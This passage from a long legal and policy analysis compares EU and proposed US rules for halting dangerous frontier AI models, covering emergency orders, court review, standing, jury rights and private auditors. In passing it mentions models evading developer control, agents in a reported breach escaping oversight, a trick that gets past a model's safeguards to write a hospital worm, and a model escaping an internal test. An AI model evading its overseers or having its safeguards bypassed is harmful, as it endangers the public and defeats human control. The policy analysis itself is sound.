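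*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, presented licensing as one option and enforcement by a supervisor as another. It called for developers to assess a model's risks before deployment and let outside experts examine the model, but it left open how a licensing agency would decide a doubtful case or what would happen if the agency did not respond.

A halfway option would let developers release models without permission but allow the government to object. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something like this days before Lutnick's letter arrived. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if, after considering an outside assessment, it found the risks unacceptable. The burden would fall on the government, and the developer could release the model if the government did not object. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection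 against political favouritism.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the developer decide whether to release a model but gives a regulator strong powers afterwards. A developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

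The developer does all of this itself, and it can put a general-purpose model on sale without a certificate or the Commission's approval.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. For these evaluations it can require access to the model, including its source code.

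If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest single penalty under the American state laws. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

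Most of the detail about what a developer should do is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety plan, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the Commission a report on each new model around the time of release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

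Signing is voluntary, and its legal effect is limited. Until the EU adopts formal technical standards, a developer can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their promises, and it must take those promises into account when it sets a fine.

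Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer has complied, though following a formal standard would. The Code states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that had followed every measure in the Code, although it would have to explain why a method it had formally assessed as adequate in August 2025 wasn't enough.

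## Stopping a dangerous model: agency order or court order

No American official has a power like the European Commission's to take a dangerous model off the market, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to improvise one from export-control law. Three proposals in Congress would create a dedicated power. They differ mainly over whether the government must persuade a judge before the model goes offline or only afterwards.

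Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Secretary of Commerce would order a dangerous model halted, and a court could review the order later. Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. He persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. They began with a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as content moderation and mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill they introduced in July is mostly about frontier models.

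Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, and the company confirmed it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* names Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the drafters of the third proposal. It would reportedly let the government block a model's release, and the company would have to go to court to challenge the decision. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text in September, Semafor reported, but the senators hadn't published it.

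### How much harm a halt requires

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use the common threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also have a listed cause. The FRONTIER Act's list, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, has three parts:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
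- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's list is shorter, covering only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would fall within the FRONTIER Act but apparently not within Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June policy paper behind the draft, also named a fourth danger, AI systems that automate AI research, which it said could amplify the other three. That danger isn't among the grounds for blocking a model.

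The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold requires "damage to, or loss of, property" from a single incident. Ten thousand unconnected frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion and still not qualify, but a worm that spreads to ten thousand companies is probably one incident. The NotPetya worm of 2017 cost its victims about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, though much of that was business lost while their computers were down. The bill's definition of property includes intangible property and excludes falls in share prices, but it doesn't settle whether lost sales count.

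No AI incident disclosed by the leading developers has come near these figures, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The power could still be useful, because an official would be acting on a forecast. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the agents had clearly evaded their developer's control. The Secretary could have halted the model by finding that such agents might foreseeably do $1 billion of damage, though he would have had no comparable disaster to cite.

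The FRONTIER Act also requires the risk to be imminent, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this is a low bar, because the risk has to exist now but the harm could be a year away. A developer would argue that Congress chose the word "imminent" to require more than that, and a court might well agree.

### The FRONTIER Act: order first, court later

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need her agreement. Normally he must also warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip the warning if the danger is too immediate to wait and he explains why in writing.

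The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can cover the whole model or only some users, uses or means of access, and it can stop the developer from using the model internally. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. He must show the developer all the information he relied on, and he has the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the Secretary, or an officer he picks, judges whether the burden has been met.

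The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after it began. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order before then. For that, he must make an actual finding of imminent catastrophic risk and give the facts and main reasons in writing. If he has published methods for assessing such risks, he must also apply them to the model. A final order issued on 14 April would run for 90 days, until 13 July. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

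The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met its conditions or the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A court can't intervene against a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless the claim is that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a company he disliked. If he issued no final order, a model could be offline for 45 days without a judge ever deciding whether the evidence was good enough. He couldn't then issue another provisional order on the same facts, which limits the abuse but doesn't make up for the time the model was offline.

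Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., can review a final order. The court must set a timetable within ten days of the developer's suit and can overturn the order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. The order stays in force during the suit unless the judge suspends it. A developer that ignores the order can't argue in a later enforcement suit that the order was invalid. Besides the $10 million daily penalty, anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

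Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm a halt would cause. The licensed auditors who assess the largest developers, however, must check that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous benefits could therefore satisfy its auditor and still be subject to a halt order.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could go to court to stop it.

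Whether this clause would protect against a repeat of June depends on the official's reason for acting. It doesn't apply if the official is worried about Chinese intelligence, or about a cyberattack that would do $300 million of damage. In those cases export controls remain available, so far as they cover AI models at all. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military intelligence, so to use the clause against the letter, Anthropic would have had to prove that a catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real reason.

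Anthropic would have been better off in some ways if Lutnick had used section 8 instead, because he would have had to give at least a preliminary basis for the order, send it to Congress within three days and let the company see his evidence at a hearing. But the June suspension lasted only 18 days, and under section 8 it could have begun and ended without any court having the power to review the evidence.

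### Anthropic's draft: court first

Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays online until a judge orders a halt. The Commerce Department must make its own detailed case that the model poses a risk, whatever an independent evaluator has found. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge must also consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

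Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model online. The omission is odd, but it may matter less than he fears, because the department must prove the danger to get an order at all, so the judge will already have heard the evidence for it. His more serious objection seems to be that the department would have to show that no alternative to a halt would prevent the catastrophe. There is nearly always an alternative that might work, such as another filter, and the department would have to rule out each one while the model was still running.

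The draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Both could be true if the bar applies only to departments other than Commerce, which runs the main system of export controls. In that case, the bar wouldn't prevent a repeat of the June suspension, which Commerce ordered.

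Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company some credit for proposing more than other developers had. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, quotes at length his comparison of the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Bullock found that Anthropic's draft gives officials a significantly weaker emergency power and almost no power to write rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives them broad rulemaking power. He thought there was a respectable reason for both choices, since these are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. He preferred Anthropic's draft on auditors' access to information, but he was much less happy that the auditors wouldn't need a government licence.

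Others were harsher. Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the lawyers who imagined the worm case in 2024, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

Hashim and Calvin both argue that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would also prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. State judges can already order a company to stop doing something that threatens the public. It's hard to know how useful this power is for frontier models, since a plaintiff would have to prove a catastrophic risk before anything had happened, probably without access to the model. But the draft would remove that option while making the federal one slow.

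Cimino answered the critics a few days after the leak. He said a court should be able to act quickly, as it can over urgent workplace dangers, but that such a large power needs safeguards against abuse. The bar, he added, couldn't be so high that nobody used the power. He also said the harm thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

The workplace comparison helps Anthropic less than it seems to. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Department also has to ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but the judge can order a halt of up to five days before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, cites this procedure and argues that AI needs one at least as fast, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He wants the government to take the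 model down first and the developer to then have a quick way to challenge the decision in court. He notes that the government already took Fable 5 down in June, but without a proper procedure.

### A report on a Friday night

Suppose an independent evaluator has been testing a model that is already on sale. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, she concludes that a new trick gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write a worm that could shut down hospital computers across the country. People on a criminal forum are already discussing the trick. She thinks an attack could come within days and do $2 billion of damage.

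Nobody in government has to know by Monday morning. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to refer such a risk to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of their conclusion, so the evaluator's final deadline is 9 p.m. on Monday. Anthropic's draft also allows 72 hours, but according to CNA they start when the assessment ends, so she might have longer if she still has a week of other tests to run.

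The referral duty also covers only some models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, explains that only very large developers would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could halt a smaller developer's model, but no evaluator would have a duty to tell him about it.

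Suppose, though, that she calls the Commerce Department straight away.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can halt the model by Monday | The Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The government |
| What is enough for a first order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof that satisfies a judge who gives Commerce no deference | Not public |
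| What the developer can do | Ask the Secretary for a hearing; go to court after a final order | Oppose the request in court | Go to court after the block |
| Who bears the loss while the evidence is unclear | The developer and its users | Possible victims | Probably the developer and its users |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could serve an order on Saturday. The evaluator's report might be his only evidence, but it could be enough for a provisional order. He could limit the order to users whose identity the developer hasn't checked, or to requests involving computer code, so that a mistaken order would do much less harm. But he isn't obliged to act. If he can't be reached, or thinks the evaluator is exaggerating, the model stays online.

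Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would spend Saturday writing a petition about a model that their department might never have tested. Federal courts hear emergencies at weekends. If the ordinary court rules apply, a judge who saw evidence of immediate and irreparable harm could issue a temporary restraining order of up to 14 days before hearing from the developer. A halt by Monday is therefore possible, but the department would have to turn one evaluator's findings into a persuasive case in about two days, and the judge would have to accept it without relying on anyone's expertise. A careful judge might want to hear from the developer's engineers first, which could take most of the following week.

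The Senate draft seems closer to the FRONTIER Act, because the government could act before going to court. The effect on a company would depend heavily on details such as whether it could get a hearing before a judge within days or would have to wait six weeks.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the model earns its developer $50 million a day, and its users would lose another $50 million a day without it. A halt from Saturday to Monday costs $300 million. If it would prevent an attack that would do $2 billion in damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of the attack is above 15%, and the threshold is lower if people might die. A mistaken halt that lasts 45 days costs $4.5 billion, more than twice the damage from the attack.

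Thin evidence can therefore justify stopping a model for a weekend but not for six weeks. This favours letting an official act first and getting the case to a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act does only the first. It relies on the Secretary to correct his own mistakes for up to 45 days, and section 8 gives the developer no compensation if he was wrong. Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting the court review provisional orders.

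Anthropic's draft protects the developer from a mistaken halt, but the hospitals could be attacked while a justified halt is delayed. Cimino says the draft doesn't absolve companies of liability and preserves state common law, so the hospitals could still sue for negligence after an attack. An evaluator's warning on the Friday would help their case a lot, especially if the developer had known about it and left the model running.

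### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, none of these designs is close to becoming law. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead with her revised version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes don't concern the emergency orders.

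Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state law because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new version should make clearer that states can regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He promised only further discussion of the federal power to block models.

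The Senate draft may be stuck. The senators drafting it were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a one-line summary by Newsquawk (2026) of a report in Punchbowl. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own framework, and her views will count for more in the new Congress.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is also still pending. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it wouldn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. Calls for some version of this power are also coming from outside the AI industry. In November, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, said the government should have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

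## How judges review a regulator's safety finding

A developer ordered to halt a model will probably challenge the order in court, since the model may earn it tens of millions of dollars a day. If an official made the decision, the judge reviews the evidence the official had and the reasons the official gave, and asks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. She may have to uphold the halt even if she thinks the model is probably safe.

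Suppose a statute lets an agency halt a model that could do more than $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property". The agency runs the model 100 times against a copy of a hospital network, and in three runs it writes a worm that gets through. The agency estimates that such a worm would cost hospitals $1.3 billion, including $600 million in revenue lost while their computers are down, and halts the model. The developer has three complaints:

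- Lost revenue isn't property damage, and without it the estimate is only $700 million.
- The copied network lacked defences that real hospitals have.
- The agency could have stopped unverified users from getting code, and left the model online for everyone else.

### What the law means

Whether lost revenue counts as property damage is a question about what the statute means, so the judge decides it herself. Under a 1984 case, *Chevron*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court can still find an agency's reading persuasive, but it no longer has to accept that reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

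At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI statute as an example of what could go wrong. Congress can't foresee how the technology will develop, so it will leave gaps, and she thought it would want people who understand AI to fill them. The majority answered that Congress can delegate such questions explicitly. The FRONTIER Act does this in places. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would write the criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", and a court would give her considerable latitude. But the bill doesn't assign anyone to decide how soon an "impending" risk must be, or whether lost sales are property, so judges would apparently settle both.

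The dispute over whether online access to Fable was an "export" was also about the meaning of a legal term. It's less clear how a court would have approached it, because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and export-control decisions are exempt from that Act's review provisions.

### Whether the evidence and reasons hold up

Judges give the agency much more latitude on the facts. They look for "substantial evidence", which means only enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, and they must also consider the evidence against the agency. Three successes in 100 runs might well be enough, even if the judge found the developer's engineers slightly more convincing.

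In the earlier example, the regulator thought a $2 million monitoring system would cut the risk of a loss from 2% to 1.8%, while the jury concluded from the same reports that the system would cut it to 1%. If reasonable people could read the reports either way, a court would have to uphold the regulator whichever figure it chose.

(Strictly, the substantial-evidence test is for decisions that follow a formal hearing, or for statutes that name it. A court reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether the order was "arbitrary" or "capricious". But the federal appeals court in Washington has held since 1984 that the two tests require the same factual support.)

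An agency also has to explain its decisions. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. It later learned that carmakers planned to use belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a kind that drivers could detach. It doubted that detachable belts would save many lives, and in 1981 it scrapped the whole requirement. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), every justice agreed that the department had acted unlawfully, because it had never considered requiring airbags only.

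Under the usual test, from *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on a factor that Congress didn't mean it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A decision is also arbitrary if its conclusion is too implausible to pass as a difference of opinion.

The developer's complaint about unverified users is therefore a good one. If the agency never considered a narrower restriction, it is in much the same position as the department that didn't consider airbags. Government lawyers can't fix the omission by offering a new reason in court, because the judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

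If the developer won, the court would normally send the matter back to the agency, which could make the same decision again with a better explanation. The court wouldn't rule that the model is safe.

### When the experts disagree

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same Court had been far more deferential to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, though nobody could be sure of this because no permanent repository had been built. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court upheld the assumption without a dissent. It reasoned that the commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer most.

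The argument for deferring to the regulator is fairly strong. Somebody has to decide before the evidence is complete, and a judge who has spent a month on the subject is unlikely to predict better than people who have spent their careers on it. In a 1989 case about a dam in Oregon, the Court added that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a judge would find the others more persuasive.

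This reasoning fits part of the hospital case well. How far a worm would spread through thousands of real networks is a prediction, and the agency's scientists disagree with the developer's about how realistic the test was. But the nuclear commission had held hearings and openly discussed the uncertainty, and its assumption was one entry in a table of estimates, some of which it had deliberately made too pessimistic. An official who halts a model over a weekend may have only one evaluator's report. The agency also has less expertise than the commission had, because nobody has decades of experience with frontier models, and the developer's staff may know more about this model than anyone in government.

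A sensible judge would probably review the test result separately from the agency's forecast. Whether the worm got through three times in 100 is an ordinary question of fact, and she can ask for the logs. She should defer more to the agency on what the result implies for real hospitals, but only if it has explained how it based the forecast on the test.

Deference can also work against caution. In *Baltimore Gas*, the court deferred to an agency that had assumed away a risk, and an environmental group lost. A court that defers to a finding that a model is too dangerous should defer just as much to a reasonable finding, on the same evidence, that the model is safe.

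It's also hard to predict how much judges will defer to an agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices paused an air-pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't properly explained whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. The four dissenters thought hardly anyone had raised this objection at the time. An AI agency that has to act within days will leave many such objections unanswered.

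### Secret test results

President Trump's June order calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities, so the developer may be unable to see the agency's best evidence. The closest precedent is probably a wind-farm case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In such cases, the government can show classified material to the judge in private.

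An AI developer would be better off than Ralls, because it could run its own tests on the model. But it wouldn't know which tasks the agency had used or whether the testers had switched off the safeguards, so it might rebut the wrong claim. The judge would be reading a technical report with nobody to point out its mistakes, and deference makes less sense when critics have had no chance to find the obvious errors. Letting a few security-cleared experts examine the report on the developer's behalf would solve much of the problem.

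The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to provide "all information" on which he relied at the developer's hearing. Oddly, this requirement has no national security exception, although the bill's rules on publishing orders do. The Secretary seems unlikely to hand over a classified test. He might rely only on unclassified evidence, or ask a court to read an exception into the rule.

### Who can sue

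To sue in federal court, a party must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer whose model an agency has halted or refused to license has standing almost automatically, and its customers may have it too. In 2025 the Supreme Court let shops that wanted to sell a company's e-cigarettes challenge the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve the products.

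Someone who thinks the agency wrongly cleared a model will find it much harder to challenge the decision in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion and didn't prescribe an abortion drug challenged decisions that had made it easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they couldn't sue, because objecting to what the government lets other people do isn't an injury. A scientist who believed that a model could help terrorists would be unable to sue for the same reason, however good her evidence.

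She could argue that the model endangers her along with everyone else, but that argument is weak because her individual risk is so small. If a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 3,400 Americans, the expected toll is 34 deaths a year, but in a country of about 340 million people her own risk is only one in 10 million. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington accepted a one in 200,000 risk of skin cancer as grounds for standing, partly because the group that sued had nearly half a million members, a few of whom would probably fall ill. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical argument in a case about forests. Standing is especially hard to establish for a catastrophic risk, because the risk is small for each person and the same for everyone.

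A hospital whose network resembled the one in the test might have a stronger claim to standing. So might a rival developer that was losing sales to the model, though it would also have to show that the statute protects interests like its own.

Even a person injured by an agency's failure to act may be unable to challenge it in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce, because an agency has to choose where to spend its time and money. Congress can overcome this presumption by telling the agency when it must act.

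Whether a court can force a regulator to act often depends on whether the statute says "may" or "shall". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so a hospital probably couldn't get a court to make him issue one, even with an alarming report from an evaluator. But he "shall" answer a developer's request to lift an order within 14 days. If he missed that deadline, the developer could ask a court to make him answer, but not to tell him what to decide.

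An agency will therefore have to defend its refusals in court far more often than its approvals. This gives officials a reason to approve models whose safety is in doubt, though fear of being blamed for a disaster could easily outweigh it.

### Fines and the right to a jury

If an agency wants to fine a developer, rather than stop or clear a model, the Seventh Amendment may require a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused a hedge-fund manager of fraud, heard the case itself and fined him $300,000. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because a fine is meant to punish, and courts with juries traditionally handled such punishments. The charge also closely resembled a common-law fraud claim.

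The Court makes an exception to the jury right for "public rights". In 1977 it allowed the government to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, partly because the detailed safety rules were unlike any common-law claim. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. A fine for filing a safety report late might fit the exception, but a fine for failing to take reasonable care probably wouldn't, because it looks much more like a negligence claim.

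Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an agency could at least announce a fine without a jury. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. A Missouri sheriff had apparently been able to look up the locations of people's phones after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury.

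The companies lost by eight votes to one. The Court reasoned that the FCC's order hadn't obliged them to pay anything. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest or hold an unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case, to a jury if the company wants one, with no weight given to the FCC's factual findings. The companies had complained that they were denied a trial, but they gave it up by paying.

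The FRONTIER Act's fines look safe under this ruling because the Attorney General would have to sue to collect them. A developer that broke the bill's disclosure rules could owe up to $1 million a day. A jury could decide whether the breach happened, and a judge would then probably set the fine, which could reach $60 million for a 60-day breach. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the jury right in such suits covers liability but not the amount. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 has a minimum fine of $1 million a day. If the Energy Department tried to collect that fine without going to court, the developer would have a good argument against it under *Jarkesy*.

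The fines of up to $10 million a day for defying a halt order raise a harder legal question, because the developer couldn't dispute a final order in the penalty suit. The jury could decide whether the developer disobeyed the order, but not whether the model was dangerous. The developer would argue that the Secretary had decided the most important fact, subject only to deferential review by a judge, and that the Supreme Court approved the FCC's system because a jury could reconsider everything.

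The government's reply seems stronger. The fine would punish the developer for disobeying an order it could already have challenged in the proper court. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had broken wartime price limits. The law barred them from disputing those limits at their criminal trial and required them to use a separate procedure instead. But *Yakus* was a wartime case, and today's Court is more protective of juries, so the government's argument isn't certain to succeed.

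Congress could copy the FCC's system and let an AI agency announce fines. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a trial. A large developer might accept a five-year wait, so a fine that can't be collected without a jury would do little to get a dangerous model offline quickly.

The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts. In 2020 California's Supreme Court held that companies had no right to a jury when the state sought penalties under its unfair-competition law. It's unclear whether that rule would apply to SB 53 penalties. If it did, a judge alone would decide whether a developer had broken its safety plan.

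### Can an AI safety agency be independent?

Courts defer to agencies partly because agencies have experts, so it matters whether a president can overrule those experts. For more than a century, Congress let the president remove the heads of some agencies only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any such reason. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

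In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that Slaughter's protection from removal was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 case that had allowed such protection. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf so that voters know whom to blame. The three dissenters objected that the ruling disrupts agencies Congress built around nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

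The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently, ruling the same day that Trump had wrongly fired one of its governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling about her chance to argue her case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. An AI agency would have no such history.

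An AI commission that wrote binding rules, licensed models or ordered halts would almost certainly count as executive, like the FTC. Congress could call it independent and give its members seven-year terms, but a president could still fire them for refusing to clear a favoured company's model. This is a serious problem for the independent licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal outlined in 2023.

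The FRONTIER Act would not make the regulator independent of the president. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly fire officials whom a department head appoints. That would make little practical difference here, since the president could fire a Secretary who refused to remove the Under Secretary. The president may also be able to fire the scientists who test the models. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the ruling was extraordinarily broad and mentioned no exception for civil service protections.

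Judges can still block some decisions made for political reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the Commerce Secretary's official reason for it was a pretext. A developer that could show the same about a halt order might win, even if the judge would otherwise have deferred to the agency's science. But courts rarely look into an official's motives without strong evidence of bad faith, and officials who are careful about what they write down leave little evidence.

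Congress could also limit a president's control by requiring the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, or by requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority that includes the other party, before the commission can act. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. If a licensing agency had too few members to act, the effect would depend on whether an unanswered application counted as approved or refused. A supermajority rule for halt orders could leave a dangerous model online while the commissioners debated.

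The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a president's restrictions on a model. Since a 1983 ruling, Congress can do that only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

Anthropic's court-first draft has the advantage that a president can't fire a federal judge. This matters more now that Congress can't create a commission whose members have similar protection. But the judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked her to, and a president could fire a Commerce Secretary who asked.

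## Private auditors and the legal value of a certificate

A legislature that doesn't trust a president to run an AI safety agency could license private companies to judge models instead. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum number of accidents, and license private regulators that seemed able to meet them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and could switch. Competition would push the regulators to find cheaper and better ways of checking models. A regulator would lose its licence if its clients missed the targets.

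Counting accidents is a poor way to judge private regulators when the risk is catastrophic. If a lax regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. In that case, the lax regulator would have a perfect record and probably most of the customers.

### Ball's safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification system. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish its own safety standards and audit its clients every year. As an incentive to join, certified developers would get a safe harbour that shields them from tort liability for other people's misuse of their models.

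Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone fraudster can't sue the phone company. Ball thinks intelligence has so many uses that nearly every crime committed with it would count as foreseeable. He also worries that, without a system like his, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, in the order that accidents happened to reach court.

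The comparison is imperfect because phone companies don't listen to calls to check for fraud, while AI developers already screen requests and refuse some of them. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury would consider whether they did this competently. Ball accepts that most industries with this kind of protection are heavily regulated, so the value of his bargain depends on how strict the private regulators are.

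His safe harbour would leave several kinds of suit open:

- suits over the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people
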